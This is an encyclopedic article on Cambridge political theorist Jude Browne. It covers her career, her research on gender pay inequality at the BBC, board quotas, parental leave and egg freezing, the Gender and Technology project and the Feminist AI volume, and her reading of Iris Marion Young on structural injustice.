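# Jude Browne's career and work on gender equality, structural injustice and technology governance

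## Career at Cambridge and the move into research on technology

Jude Browne is a political theorist at the University of Cambridge who works on gender equality, responsibility for injustice, and the public regulation of new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). She heads the university's Department of Politics and International Studies (POLIS) and is a Fellow of King's College. She is also the Jessica and Peter Frankopan Director of the university's Centre for Gender Studies, but is on leave from the Centre while she heads the department.

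Browne's early work was about pay and jobs, and she came to AI late. The two subjects are connected by the idea of structural injustice, which means harm to a social group that results from many people and institutions pursuing ordinary, accepted aims, rather than from one wrongdoer's act. Women's lower pay can come about in this way, and so can the skewed output of a computer system that learned from decades of ordinary hiring decisions. Her years of work on the first problem therefore gave her some of the tools for the second. She also directed a centre that drew on as many as 25 Cambridge departments, and through it she came to lead a joint project with the university's AI researchers.

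### Education, posts and prizes

Browne has spent nearly all of her career at Cambridge. According to *Professor Jude Browne*, a profile from the university's Bennett School of Public Policy, she studied Social and Political Sciences at Clare College from 1996 to 1999. She then held a post-doctoral fellowship at Downing College, a European Commission fellowship and a Nuffield fellowship. The profile gives the dates 2001 to 2006 after the last of these, and it is unclear whether they cover all three. In 2007 she became a University Teaching Officer, Cambridge's term for the holder of an established academic post.

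Browne did her doctorate early in this period, though none of her Cambridge profiles gives the date. She wrote the thesis in the Faculty of Social and Political Sciences under the sociologist R. M. Blackburn, with money from the Economic and Social Research Council, Britain's main public funder of social science. She later drew on its empirical work in writing about unequal pay. In *Resolving Gender Pay Inequality?*, Browne (2004) examined whether companies could close the British pay gap through their own governance, without conventional state social policy. The article lists her as a Fellow of Downing. Her first book, *Sex Segregation and Inequality in the Modern Labour Market*, followed in 2006.

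Browne's research in these years went well beyond pay. According to *Professor Jude Browne*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), she examined explanations of gender inequality from several disciplines: numerical measures, theories from sociology, psychology and economics, biological accounts of sex differences, and the more abstract arguments of political philosophy. She then studied how courts enforce social rights, such as how the European Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights apply the principle of equal treatment in sex discrimination cases. In her later work on technology, she also disputes an explanation of an inequality and then asks which institution could act on it.

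It is unclear when she became head of POLIS, because no Cambridge page gives a starting date. She cannot have begun before 2018, when Jason Sharman took over the headship from David Runciman. She held the post by September 2024, because *Professorship of Politics*, a job advertisement on Cambridge Network with a closing date of 15 September 2024, directs enquiries to her as Head of Department. She may have held it a year earlier. The bookseller Hugendubel's entry for *Feminist AI*, published in October 2023, includes an author note that gives her the title, but publishers and shops revise such notes. In August 2026 both the Bennett School and CSaP still listed her as head, and POLIS had announced no successor in its news up to 1 October. She very probably remains in post in December 2026.

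According to the University of Cambridge Department of Politics and International Studies' *Professor Jude Browne*, she has won the university's Pilkington Prize for teaching and was the first winner of the department's Aaron Rapport Prize, also for teaching. She still teaches undergraduates. King's College, Cambridge's *Jude Browne* lists her as Director of Studies for the second part of the degree in Human, Social and Political Sciences, the college role that oversees students' work in a subject.

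### The Centre for Gender Studies

Juliet Mitchell, a scholar of psychoanalysis whose books include *Psychoanalysis and Feminism*, founded the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies. In the Centre's *Annual Report Academic Year 2017/18*, she recalls that feminism was facing a backlash at the time, and that the founders wanted to "take to the hills", away from the fighting, and set up a place where scholars could think seriously about oppression based on gender. The Centre is multidisciplinary, and a student may take classes from an archaeologist, a lawyer and a specialist in human evolution. It welcomes feminist, queer and transgender theory without committing itself to any one of them. It offers a doctorate and a master's degree, the MPhil, which first ran in 2010–11, and holds public lectures and research seminars.

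In 2008 the Staples Trust, one of the Sainsbury Family Charitable Trusts (SFCT), gave the university a major donation to pay for a director of its Centre for Gender Studies. According to SFCT's *University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies*, this secured the first permanent post of its kind at Cambridge, and Browne was the first to hold it. In a publication marking the funder's anniversary, where such praise is to be expected, she credits the gift, and the personal support of Jessica and Peter Frankopan, with inspiring later donors. The Centre's accounts of its own activity show that it did receive other money. By 2018 its donors included David and Primrose Bell, Cambridge University Press and The Women's Foundation in Hong Kong, which had by then paid for five master's students. Carl Djerassi, the chemist known for his part in inventing the contraceptive pill, had endowed a visiting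 professorship in honour of his wife, the scholar Diane Middlebrook. Its holders included Judith Butler, Nancy Fraser and Seyla Benhabib.

One of those visitors, the philosopher of science Sandra Harding, held the professorship in the autumn of 2017. She wrote afterwards that Browne's success in raising money for the Centre, and in guiding it through the university's difficult policies, had "truly impressed" her. The praise comes from a guest's letter of thanks that the Centre itself printed, but Harding had done similar work, having directed a women's studies programme at Delaware and a feminist research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles.

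Browne's work in the post is best documented for the academic year 2017–18, when she chaired the Centre's academic committee and sat on its management committee under the classicist Robin Osborne. The MPhil had 23 students that year, despite a university cap on offers. Browne lectured in its strand on public policy and social justice and supervised theses close to her own interests. One master's student was writing about wage negotiation and structural inequality, another about the attitudes of the people who shaped the Modern Slavery Act of 2015, and a doctoral student was comparing fathers' use of parental leave in four European countries. At the Centre's public events, the classicist Mary Beard discussed the silencing of women's voices with the Oxford historian Peter Frankopan. Browne interviewed Helen Clark, the former prime minister of New Zealand, about her life in politics and her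 candidacy for Secretary-General of the United Nations.

Browne also edited three collections on gender for Cambridge University Press: *The Future of Gender* (2007, though her department lists it under 2012), *Dialogue, Politics and Gender* (2013) and *Why Gender?* (2021). The first came out in the year she took up her teaching post. The last came out while the project on AI was under way, so she continued to work on gender after becoming interested in technology.

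### From fertility technology to AI

The first technology Browne studied closely was egg freezing. In 2017–18 she finished two pieces of research, which the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies summarised in its report for the year. In one, she criticised ethicists, including Julian Savulescu of Oxford, who promote egg freezing as a way to make women and men more equal. She had presented this work to the public in October 2017 at the Cambridge Festival of Ideas, under the title "Egg Freezing: The New Way To The Top?". In the other, she examined the decline of the public body, the kind of state-funded organisation that regulates an industry at arm's length from ministers. This research raised two questions that she later also asked about AI: whether a technology sold as a remedy for inequality leaves the causes of that inequality alone, and who is supposed to oversee the industry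 that sells it.

Browne's contact with AI researchers came through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge centre that studies the social and ethical consequences of AI and lists her as an Associate Fellow. In 2017–18 she supervised Clementine Collett's master's thesis on the professional performance of gender. According to CogX's *Clemi Collett*, a speaker's biography, Collett later worked as Browne's research assistant in POLIS and wrote the report *AI and Gender* for the Leverhulme Centre with Sarah Dillon, a Cambridge literary scholar. Browne and Lauren Wilcox, her deputy at the Centre for Gender Studies, were among the report's peer reviewers, before the two centres had a joint project.

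### The Gender and Technology project

The project ran from September 2020 to September 2022. Browne led it as Principal Investigator, together with Stephen Cave, the director of the Leverhulme Centre. Christina Gaw, of the investment firm Gaw Capital, paid for it, and two post-doctoral researchers held posts named after her. Eleanor Drage worked on feminist, anti-racist and queer theory and how to use it to examine technical systems. Kerry Mackereth, who now publishes as Kerry McInerney, studied histories of gendered and racialised violence and how AI might reproduce or excuse them. Mackereth came from Browne's own centre, where she had taken the MPhil in 2016–17 with a thesis called "How to be a Domestic Cyborg" and then begun a doctorate on women's political self-sacrifice.

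The University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *Gender & Technology Research Project* explains the reasoning behind the project. An AI system built within an unequal society can repeat and intensify that society's inequalities, although many people see AI as a neutral tool that makes fairer decisions than humans do. As a result, an attempt to reduce inequality with AI may make it worse. The team therefore looked at both how AI affects existing inequalities and who makes it, since the make-up of the workforce may affect the design of the product. They wanted to give companies practical tools drawn from intersectional feminism, the strand of feminist thought concerned with how gender combines with race, class and other divisions, and to bring ideas from industry into gender studies.

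Much of the documented work with industry took place in workshops. The team held two by invitation in November 2020, both on the responsible collection and use of data, the categories into which AI systems sort people, and consumerism and commodification. Researchers from AI Now, an American institute that studies the social effects of AI, attended the first. The University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *Previous Events, Seminars and Workshops* lists participants in the second, including members of the Egyptian machine learning community and several businesses, among them the consultancy PwC, the self-driving company Wayve and the Arabic-language publisher Mawdoo3.

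An attendance list is weak evidence of influence, and the Centre names no product or policy that a company changed as a result. The most specific claim is in a biographical page, *Eleanor Drage*, which credits her with using feminist and anti-racist theory to help resolve AI ethics problems at a major technology multinational. The page does not name the company or describe the problems.

Browne's part was to lead the project and, later, to co-edit the book that came of it. The public speaking fell mostly to others. In the Centre's list of events between November 2020 and June 2021, the speakers identified by name are Drage, Mackereth, Cave and Kanta Dihal, a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre. The same holds for the project's best-known findings, which are sometimes easy to credit to its director because her name stands at the head of it. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's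 *AI and Gender* sets out who wrote what:

- Drage and McInerney wrote "Does AI De-Bias Recruitment?", an article on hiring software and its makers' promise to remove differences between groups. Drage also worked with final-year computer science students on an interactive tool that exposes the faulty logic of systems claiming to read a candidate's personality from the face.
- Cave, Dihal, Drage and McInerney studied popular films released between 1920 and 2020. Of the 116 AI professionals they found on screen, nine were women, and no woman had been the sole director of a major AI film.
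- Drage and Federica Frabetti examined Dataminr, a service that analyses events in real time. They found that, in police use, it more readily classed a gathering of Black and Brown people as a protest that might be dangerous.
- Drage and McInerney created and present *The Good Robot*, a podcast in which they ask feminist thinkers and technologists what good technology would be. It had passed 40,000 downloads by November 2023.

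Browne is not an author of any of these. Her own writing on AI is about political responsibility and regulation, with little on the design of particular systems.

### The volume *Feminist AI*

Browne, Cave, Drage and McInerney edited *Feminist AI: Critical Perspectives on Algorithms, Data, and Intelligent Machines*, which Oxford University Press published in October 2023. The University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies launched the book on 3 November at an event in St John's College that also marked the end of the project. The speakers included Su Lin Blodgett of Microsoft, and Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, who wrote *Data Feminism*.

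The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence calls the book the first multidisciplinary volume on feminist approaches to AI. Cave directs the centre, so it has an interest in praising the book, but the chapters do cover a wide range of subjects. The study of AI scientists in film became one chapter. In another, Apolline Taillandier traces the history of Logo, a programming language, as a feminist project. McInerney writes about predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it, from the standpoint of feminist abolitionism. That movement wants to abolish policing and prisons and distrusts attempts to reform them. Drage and Frabetti bring in performativity, the theory that acts of naming and classifying help to produce the identities they seem to describe. On that view, a system that labels a crowd as a threat helps to create that identity as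 well as guessing at it.

These approaches are hard to reconcile. A company that wants to remove bias from its policing software could make some use of better data and categories, and the project offered to discuss both in its workshops. An abolitionist would tell the same company to stop selling the software. The project said it hoped to help its industry partners benefit from AI while limiting the harm, which is closer to the first position, but the book also includes the second. Browne's chapter, on AI and structural injustice, adds a concern with politics and public institutions.

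She has continued that line of research since. In 2024 she gave the Alan Turing Lecture on "AI and Political Responsibility", and that year Oxford University Press published *What Is Structural Injustice?*, which she edited with the political theorist Maeve McKeown. Cambridge University Press published her book *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* in February 2025. According to the University of Cambridge Department of Politics and International Studies, she is writing another book, *Lay Governance*, with Phil Parvin.

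## Sex inequality at work, equality law and egg freezing

Women and men tend to do different jobs. At the BBC in 1998, 98% of personnel assistants were women, and none of the technicians were. Browne's early work was about why this pattern, called sex segregation, persists and when it amounts to inequality. These are separate questions because women and men can do different jobs without either being disadvantaged. This would be the case if every librarian were a woman and every electrician a man, but both jobs had the same pay and standing.

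### Measuring segregation

Browne took this distinction from Robert Blackburn, her doctoral supervisor. He had worked with Jennifer Jarman on how to measure segregation, as in their *Occupational Gender Segregation* (1997). *Explaining gender segregation* (2002), by Blackburn, Browne and colleagues, divides overall segregation into two components. Vertical segregation is the part that brings inequality, for instance in pay, while horizontal segregation is difference without inequality.

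The two components are at right angles, like the sides of a rectangle, and overall segregation is the diagonal. Pythagoras's theorem then gives the relation between them:

O² = V² + H²

Here O is overall segregation, V is vertical and H is horizontal. Overall segregation runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that no occupation contains both sexes. Suppose V is 0.25 and H is 0.60 in one country. Then O² is 0.0625 + 0.36 = 0.4225, and O is 0.65. If V is 0.39 and H is 0.52 in another country, O is again 0.65. The two countries have the same overall segregation, but the second has 56% more vertical segregation, which is the kind that matters for equality.

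Overall segregation can be a badly misleading measure of inequality, though many researchers had used it as one. Blackburn and colleagues report that it tends to be higher in countries where women have more political and economic power. It is particularly high in Sweden and unusually low in Japan. Vertical segregation, by contrast, may well fall as women gain power.

The answer also depends on how one ranks the jobs. Men in Britain tend to hold higher-ranked jobs than women if the ranking is by pay, the measure used in Browne's own study. There is little difference by general social standing, with a slight advantage to women, partly because so many men do low-skilled manual work.

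### The BBC study

The evidence in Browne's *Sex Segregation and Inequality in the Modern Labour Market* (2006) comes from a case study of the BBC. She collected it for her thesis, finished in 2000, and first published the main figures in *Gender Pay Inequity* (2002), then in the 2004 article on company governance.

Browne wanted to know why a pay gap persists at an employer that is trying to close it. In 2001 the Kingsmill Review, a government inquiry to which she was a consultant, had recommended that companies audit their own pay. It expected them to correct the gap out of self-interest, and it named the BBC as a model. The BBC gave 18 weeks of maternity leave on full pay and two weeks of paid paternity leave, and it took targets for women into account when senior executives applied for bonuses. Browne reasoned that any causes of unequal pay she found there would probably be stronger at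 employers that made less effort.

Her data covered all 19,139 full-time staff in 1998, in 79 occupations and 12 pay grades. Women were 49% of the staff, but 78% of those in grade 3 and only 32% of those in the top grade. She then sorted the occupations by their share of women:

| Type of occupation | Share of women | Share of staff | Mean pay grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female-dominated | above 59% | 31% | 3.9 |
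| Mixed | 39–59% | 36% | 7.0 |
| Male-dominated | below 39% | 33% | 6.7 |

Mixed occupations had the highest mean grade, so Browne concluded that men do not gain from segregation at women's expense. She also concluded that the BBC rewarded women and men equally within the mixed occupations. The averages do not establish this, because each one combines the grades of women and men. Women made up at most 39% of the staff in any grade from 6 upwards. Browne noted that this imbalance was partly due to age, since many senior staff had been students when far fewer women went to university.

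Browne then showed the chart of pay grades to 50 employees, 27 women and 23 men, and interviewed them about how they explained it. Over half said that managers often saw women as an "inevitable liability" because they might have children and be away. One senior woman said she understood why men in their early thirties were favoured, since maternity leave was so disruptive to teams. Everyone mentioned the shortage of affordable childcare, and almost everyone said that senior women could more often pay for childcare themselves.

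Browne used these answers to describe a loop, part of what she called the "herding effect". Because leave and childcare are inadequate, women and men make different choices about work and family. Managers take these choices as evidence of what each sex wants, and favour men. Women's prospects then get worse, which gives them even more reason to be the ones who cut back on work.

The loop is plausible, but we cannot tell from the study how much of the pay gap it causes. Apart from the most senior staff, the interviewees had volunteered by answering an email, and they were describing what they thought managers were thinking. Browne also left out part-time workers to compare like with like. Nationally, the pay gap at the time was 41% for part-time workers and 19% for full-time workers. The general pattern has lasted, however. *Gender segregation* (2024), a study of the UK from 2005 to 2020,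 found that women's uneven distribution across sectors was still a major reason for differences in wages and contracts.

### The explanations she rejects

The economist Gary Becker explained the pay gap by human capital, meaning the skills and experience that a worker brings to a job. On his account, women acquire less of it because they spend, or expect to spend, more time on the home. Blackburn and colleagues object that the argument is circular because economists infer from women's lower pay that their skills are worth less. They also point out that if men earn more for any reason, a couple who want the most money will put the man's job first, and he will go on earning more. This explains how a gap continues without appealing to human capital.

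The sociologist Catherine Hakim put more weight on preferences. She divided women into about 20% centred on work, about 20% centred on home, and a majority who adapt. Browne and her colleagues reply that people choose among the options they can afford, so their choices are poor evidence of what they want. The BBC interviews include some clear cases, such as a father who had looked after his daughter full-time for three months, loved it, and went back to work because the family needed the money. Fifty interviews at one employer cannot show how common such cases are. Hakim never denied that circumstances limit women's choices; she and Browne's group disagree about how much. Browne later published a chapter by Hakim in *The Future of Gender*.

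She also criticised the theory of patriarchy, which holds that men keep women out of the better jobs. In her view it treats men as far more organised than they are and women as passive victims. It also fits badly with the decline of coal, steel and shipbuilding, which cost many men their jobs while service work for women grew. By 1998 women were a majority of the workforce in Liverpool, Glasgow and Manchester.

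The group instead offers something closer to a history. Education expanded, the mix of occupations changed, and it became easier for married women to take jobs. Between 1911 and 1991, clerks rose from 3.3% to 28% of female employees in Britain, but only from 5.1% to 6.8% of male employees. Employers needed clerks, and the people available were mostly women. This account fits the facts, though it is hard to say in advance what evidence could refute it.

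### Quotas and the critical mass marker

When Browne turned to company boards, women held 17.4% of directorships (541 of 3,103) in the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. Norway had required boards to have at least 40% of each sex, with companies ultimately facing liquidation if they did not comply, and its boards had reached 44% women. In 2012 the European Commission proposed that women hold 40% of non-executive directorships, the board posts without a management role.

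In *corporate boards quotas for women and political theory*, a short version of her *Political Studies* article, Browne accepts most of the case for quotas. The philosopher Louis Pojman objected that quotas replace merit with sex. Browne answers that selection is hardly neutral now, since interviewers tend to favour people like themselves. She also agrees with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin that nobody has a right to a particular post, so a quota does not violate the rights of the man who fails to get it.

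But she thinks two problems remain. A quota may promote people who lack the experience for the job. And British equality law protects nine characteristics, including age, religion and disability. If past prejudice is enough to justify a quota for women, it seems to justify quotas for the other groups too.

The "critical mass marker" is her answer to both. It works as follows:

- **Trigger.** A disproportionately large cluster of women, or of any other group, persists just below a level that few of them reach.
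- **Duty.** The institution must meet a quota for that level, in proportion to the size of the cluster and subject to a state regulator. If it fails, it has to justify itself to the regulator, case by case.
- **Justification.** The cluster shows that there are candidates with the right experience, and that chance is unlikely to explain why they are stuck. Nobody has to find a manager who discriminated.

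The BBC figures suggest how this might work in practice, although Browne does not apply the marker to them. Women were 68% of the staff in grade 4, 47% in grade 5 and 29% in grade 6. A regulator could ask the BBC to explain that drop. But the marker works best where staff move up through a single line of jobs, so the regulator would also have to ask whether the women in grade 5 were in jobs that could lead to grade 6. A secretary, for example, is unlikely to be a candidate for an engineering post.

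The main objection to Browne's proposal is that it does nothing for people who never get onto the career ladder. A firm with no women managers has no cluster below the board and so no quota at that level. Browne accepts this, but says that the absence of a cluster may be a sign of deeper injustice, for example in education, and may justify stronger measures, including other quotas. She also intends the marker to apply at every level of an organisation and at its point of entry, so a firm could not avoid quotas simply by blocking women lower down. Two practical gaps remain. She does not specify how large a cluster must be, and companies published very little about who worked at which level.

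In 2022 the EU instead adopted a version of the Commission's proposal, which set listed companies a target of 40% of non-executive directors, or 33% of all directors, from the under-represented sex by the end of June 2026. Smaller companies are exempt. Like Browne's marker, the law may require a company to prove that it treated a rejected candidate properly, but it sets a single target for the top level only. The UK had left the EU by then, but since 2022 its financial regulator has asked listed companies to report whether women make up 40% of their boards, and to explain why if they don't.

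### Parental leave and social rights

A quota does not change a manager's reasons for preferring men. If managers prefer men because they expect only women to be away from work, one remedy is to make men just as likely to be away. Browne therefore called for national law to provide paid parental leave for both sexes. Employers could not achieve this alone. Only nine of the 50 companies in the Kingsmill Review had agreed to audit their pay, and even the BBC, which did what the Review recommended, had a large pay gap.

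A legal right is not always enough. In 1999 Britain introduced three months of unpaid leave for each parent of a child up to the age of five. Fathers at the BBC told Browne that they would like to take it but could not afford to.

These fathers lacked what the economist Amartya Sen calls a capability, meaning something a person is really able to do and not merely allowed to do by law. Browne applied the idea to European law with Simon Deakin, a Cambridge labour lawyer, and the economist Frank Wilkinson in "Capabilities, Social Rights and the European Market Order", a paper they presented in Brussels in 2002. They treat social rights as a way of giving people capabilities by law. Applied to leave, such a right would take effect when a child arrives, keep the parent's job open and replace enough of the pay to make the leave usable. They argue that social rights can also help a market to work,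 because they let people take part in it who otherwise could not. They make this argument in reply to the usual objection that such rights raise the cost of hiring and get in the way of the market.

Browne (2013), in *The Default Model*, asks how far the state should support fathers in caring for children, or even compel them. Existing policies tried to encourage men to do more through better-paid leave or a change in attitudes, and most scholars agreed that these policies had fallen short. A default instead applies to everyone who does not opt out. Her title, and her use of research on organ donation, where some countries presume consent, suggest a rule that puts a father on leave when his child is born unless he declines it. Gheaus and Robeyns (2011), in *Equality-Promoting Parental Leave*, had already proposed a model based on defaults, arguing that it serves parental care and gender justice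 while restricting individual choice the least.

One objection is that fathers will opt out because they need the money or because their managers disapprove. Good pay would solve the first problem. A default addresses the second by changing what managers expect, since men no longer have to explain why they want leave and turning it down becomes the unusual choice.

Later law has relied more on leave that one parent cannot transfer to the other. A 2019 EU directive gives each parent at least four months, of which nine weeks are paid and non-transferable. The British scheme of shared parental leave, in force since 2015, gives the leave to the mother by default and lets her transfer part of it to her partner. This default is close to the opposite of the one Browne's argument calls for. Matysova (2024) found that the scheme entrenches the mother's role as the parent who takes most of the time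 off.

### Egg freezing

Some large employers have tried to ease the conflict between careers and children by paying for women to delay having children. In 2014 Facebook and Apple announced that they would cover elective egg freezing, in which a woman without a medical need stores eggs for later use. Vitrification, a flash-freezing method that avoids damaging ice crystals, had made the technique much more practical. According to the legal scholar Imogen Goold's Gresham College lecture *Freezing Eggs and Delaying Fertility* (2022), the UK had 2,377 egg freezing cycles in 2019, about ten times as many as a decade earlier.

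Goold and Savulescu defended egg freezing in 2009, partly as a means to equality, because it gives women some of the freedom men have to have children late. Browne, who criticised Savulescu among other ethicists, disputes such hopes for the workplace in *Technology, Fertility and Public Policy* and argues for public policy with a wider structural focus.

If a company pays for a 32-year-old woman to freeze her eggs, she gains several years in which to be promoted, and she may be very glad of them. But her manager still expects her to be away at some point and doesn't expect the same of her male colleagues, so the loop that Browne found at the BBC could continue. The company has delayed her absence without removing the penalty for it. If many of her colleagues also freeze their eggs, a woman who has a child at 32 may even look less committed than before.

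Much of Browne's evidence is about how companies and clinics present the choice to freeze eggs. In *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance*, she discusses the benefits that multinational companies offer, the sale of egg freezing as "fertility insurance", and *Lean In*, the career guide by Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg. She also borrows the philosopher Sally Haslanger's term "choice architecture" for the way social arrangements shape people's options.

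Defenders of egg freezing can answer that a woman of 35 does not have time to wait for better leave laws, which might not help her anyway. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Egg freezing in the UK* notes that most women who freeze their eggs for social reasons are single, and that small studies report the lack of a committed partner as a common reason. Egg freezing suits these women because it does not require them to choose a partner or a donor. This is a good reason to let women use it, and Browne's argument does not require anyone to stop them. But it does little to support the claim about equality at work, because egg freezing is unlikely to help women's careers much if they often do it for other reasons.

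It is harder to tell whether the benefit does harm. Karey Harwood warns in *Egg Freezing and the Feminist Quest for Equality in the Workplace* that it may work against efforts to change the American workplace. But an employer could easily pay for both egg freezing and generous leave, and some may. Settling the matter would require comparing firms that offer the benefit with similar firms that do not, to see which improved their leave and promoted more mothers.

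## Who is responsible when no one is at fault: Browne's reading of Iris Marion Young

Some managers in Browne's BBC study may have discriminated against women, but much of what held women back there, such as the lack of affordable childcare, did not depend on discrimination. Even if an inquiry had punished every manager who broke the law, women would probably still have been stuck in the lower grades. Browne drew on the work of Iris Marion Young (1949–2006), a political theorist at the University of Chicago, to ask who is responsible for changing such conditions.

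Young's fullest answer is in *Responsibility for Justice*, which she left unfinished and Oxford University Press published in 2011, five years after her death. In it she argues against the idea behind the American welfare reforms of 1996, that poor people should be held responsible for their own poverty. In a review also titled *Responsibility for Justice*, Risse (2011) points out that the book mentions the financial collapse of 2008, although Young's husband wrote that the text was almost exactly as she left it in 2005, so it is unclear how much others edited it. Some passages also contradict each other, so anyone who defends Young has to choose between them.

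### Sandy's story

Young's main example is Sandy, an invented woman whose story she tells in detail in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), a lecture at the University of Kansas. Sandy is a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and commutes more than three hours a day by bus. A developer buys her building to turn it into condominiums, so she has to move. Apartments near the mall are too expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a car so that she can live further out, and after two months she finds a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from work. The landlord wants the usual deposit of three months' rent, but she has already spent the money and now faces homelessness.

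Sandy has done nothing wrong, and it is hard to find anyone else who has. Her old landlord sold a building he was entitled to sell. Developers had a reason to convert such buildings because young professionals wanted to live in the centre, and planners had decided long before where the roads and railway lines would go. But a city with this kind of housing market will predictably leave some people without a decent home, so Young calls Sandy's situation a structural injustice rather than bad luck like being struck by lightning.

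People usually assign responsibility by asking who caused a harm and whether that person was at fault. Young calls this the liability model. She includes in it moral blame, legal guilt and strict liability, under which someone must answer for a harm even if they did not intend it. The model is mostly about the past. Under it, a harm is a departure from an acceptable normal state, and finding one person guilty usually clears the others. Young thinks we need the model. She wrote that banks that refuse to lend in certain neighbourhoods and landlords who neglect their buildings deserve blame and punishment. But punishing them would not end the shortage of affordable housing.

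For the shortage, she proposes what she later called the social connection model. Everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to change it, even though they are not to blame for it. Young calls this political responsibility, and people meet it by joining with others to change the process. It falls on Sandy too, who has the most at stake and a good idea of what would help. People have a lot of discretion over what to do, and in the book Young suggests that they consider how much power they have, how much they benefit from the injustice, what interest they have in ending it, and which existing groups they could act through.

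### Untraceability and structural actions

Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024) collects fourteen chapters and followed an online workshop at Cambridge in March 2021. The contributors disagree about what structural injustice is, and so do the two editors. Browne had published a version of her chapter in the journal *Contemporary Political Theory* in 2023. She starts from Young's repeated point that we cannot trace a structural injustice back to the particular people or organisations that caused it. Browne treats this as a defining feature. For her, an injustice that we can trace to someone at fault is of another kind, and the liability model covers it.

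Browne calls the habits, beliefs and acts that lie behind a structural injustice "structural actions". Renting a flat is one example. These actions are legitimate by the law and morals of the day. We may suspect that they are connected to the injustice in some convoluted way, but we cannot meaningfully trace the link. Browne limits this claim to a given time and place, because researchers may later find a link that nobody can see now.

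This is stricter than anything in Young, who said in her lecture only that tracing is impossible "in most cases". Young also thought that a complete account of what happens to poor tenants would include many specific wrongs. Browne admits that she is reading Young selectively, and in *The Problem of Structural Injustice*, the first chapter of her book on technology, she describes her approach as contrary to current thinking (Browne, 2025). Her reason is political. If people recognise an injustice only when they can find a culprit, they will treat Sandy's troubles as a misfortune and do nothing about them.

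### The critics

Madison Powers and Ruth Faden, in their book *Structural Injustice* (2019), doubt that anyone can separate cases where someone is at fault from cases where no one is. They count human trafficking, police misconduct and voter suppression as familiar examples of structural injustice. Browne replies that a trafficker commits a traceable wrong, however much poverty drove his victims towards him. The trafficking therefore falls under liability, though the poverty may be structural. This division is sensible because the police can arrest the trafficker while the government deals with the poverty. But Browne accepts that real cases are mixed and hard to disentangle, so anyone who uses her definition must first separate the traceable wrongs in each case from the structural ones.

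Christian Barry and Kate Macdonald think Young made liability too narrow. In their example, ten people push a rock down a hill and it crushes a car. Any five of them could have done it, so no one person's push was necessary, yet all ten are liable. Browne agrees that all ten are liable, but says Young would have agreed too, since her account of liability included strict liability. Browne adds that pushing a rock at a car is not a legitimate everyday act.

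Her second point is better than her first. In an earlier review essay, *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Barry and Luara Ferracioli quote a passage in which Young says that a person is liable only if the harm would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without their actions. By this test none of the ten is liable. Lawyers widely reject the test because, if two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house and the fires join, it would hold neither of them liable. So Young's account of liability was narrower than Browne allows, or at least inconsistent. A corrected version would make more people and companies liable, such as the clothing brands whose demands for low costs and fast delivery discourage factory owners from improving safety. It would not obviously make the young professionals in Sandy's city liable.

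Browne says that Andrea Sangiovanni's objection gave her the most difficulty. Sangiovanni adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is wired to a torture machine with fifty million switches, each operated by a different person. No single switch makes a difference he can feel, but together they cause him severe pain. The switches also work the lights in people's homes, so nobody can turn on the lights without adding to the current. Everyone knows this. Sangiovanni thinks that people who keep using their lights anyway are treating the man as an inferior. He sees structural injustice in the same way, as a form of indirect discrimination for which people can be at fault without intending harm.

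Browne makes two replies. The first is that torturing a man is nothing like the ordinary, accepted behaviour Young had in mind. The second is that the link is too direct, because we know exactly which people are connected to the machine, and they could stop the torture with some fairly simple rewiring. In a housing market, by contrast, nobody can find a reasonable alternative alone. But in Sangiovanni's example, people also can't avoid contributing unless they organise together to rewire the network, which is much like what Young asks of people in Sandy's city. Browne also describes the people in Sangiovanni's example as ignorant at first, although Sangiovanni says each of them knows.

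Jugov (2025), reviewing *What is Structural Injustice?* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, gives Browne's second reply, though not quite as Browne wrote it. In Jugov's version, people may know that they are taking part in an injustice such as global capitalism without knowing how to stop it, whereas the people with the switches know exactly what to do. This argument is stronger than Browne's because it does not depend on whether the link is traceable.

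Martha Nussbaum raised a simpler objection in her foreword to Young's book. She argued that if someone ought to help change an unjust structure and does not, she eventually becomes guilty of that failure, so a forward-looking responsibility leads to blame for past inaction.

Browne answers with the example of Rosa, who rents a house in suburban London with her partner and children because she has to commute to a job in the centre. Other people in the city are homeless. Rosa could campaign for affordable housing, and it would be good if she did, but Browne denies that she is at fault if she only votes for politicians who promise to deal with homelessness. Homelessness also comes from family poverty, bad schools, abusive relationships and mental illness, and no one can trace how Rosa's rent contributes to any particular case. She is connected just as loosely to a great many other injustices,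 and it is unclear whether she should take up 2,000 of them or 20,000. Browne calls this the "liability scale problem", and thinks Nussbaum's view would make politics impossible because Rosa would have to take up all of them.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks we must act on every injustice we contribute to, but Nussbaum doesn't have to claim that. If Rosa could easily help with one campaign in her life and never does, Nussbaum can say Rosa is at fault for that without asking her to take up 20,000 causes.

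### Imperfect responsibility

Browne takes her description of what Rosa owes from another critic, Jeffrey Reiman. In 2012 he argued that Young had no theory of justice and so could not distinguish injustice from bad luck. He suggested that perhaps Sandy was just unfortunate, and that others should help her as they would help any innocent person in trouble. He mentioned in passing that this might be an imperfect duty, meaning that people must do what they can but have no fixed list of tasks.

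Browne rejects the appeal to charity and holds Rosa responsible because she takes part in the housing market, whether or not she feels sorry for anyone. But Browne keeps the idea of imperfection and calls the result "imperfect responsibility". She compares it with Amartya Sen's view of human rights, in which nobody can secure every right of every person, but everyone can think seriously about where they could make a difference and then act sensibly. What Rosa owes depends on her position and resources. She may owe little or nothing for most injustices, and a serious effort with other people for a few. This also protects people in Sandy's position, because they contribute to the housing market too, and a strict duty to reform it could be a heavy burden on them.

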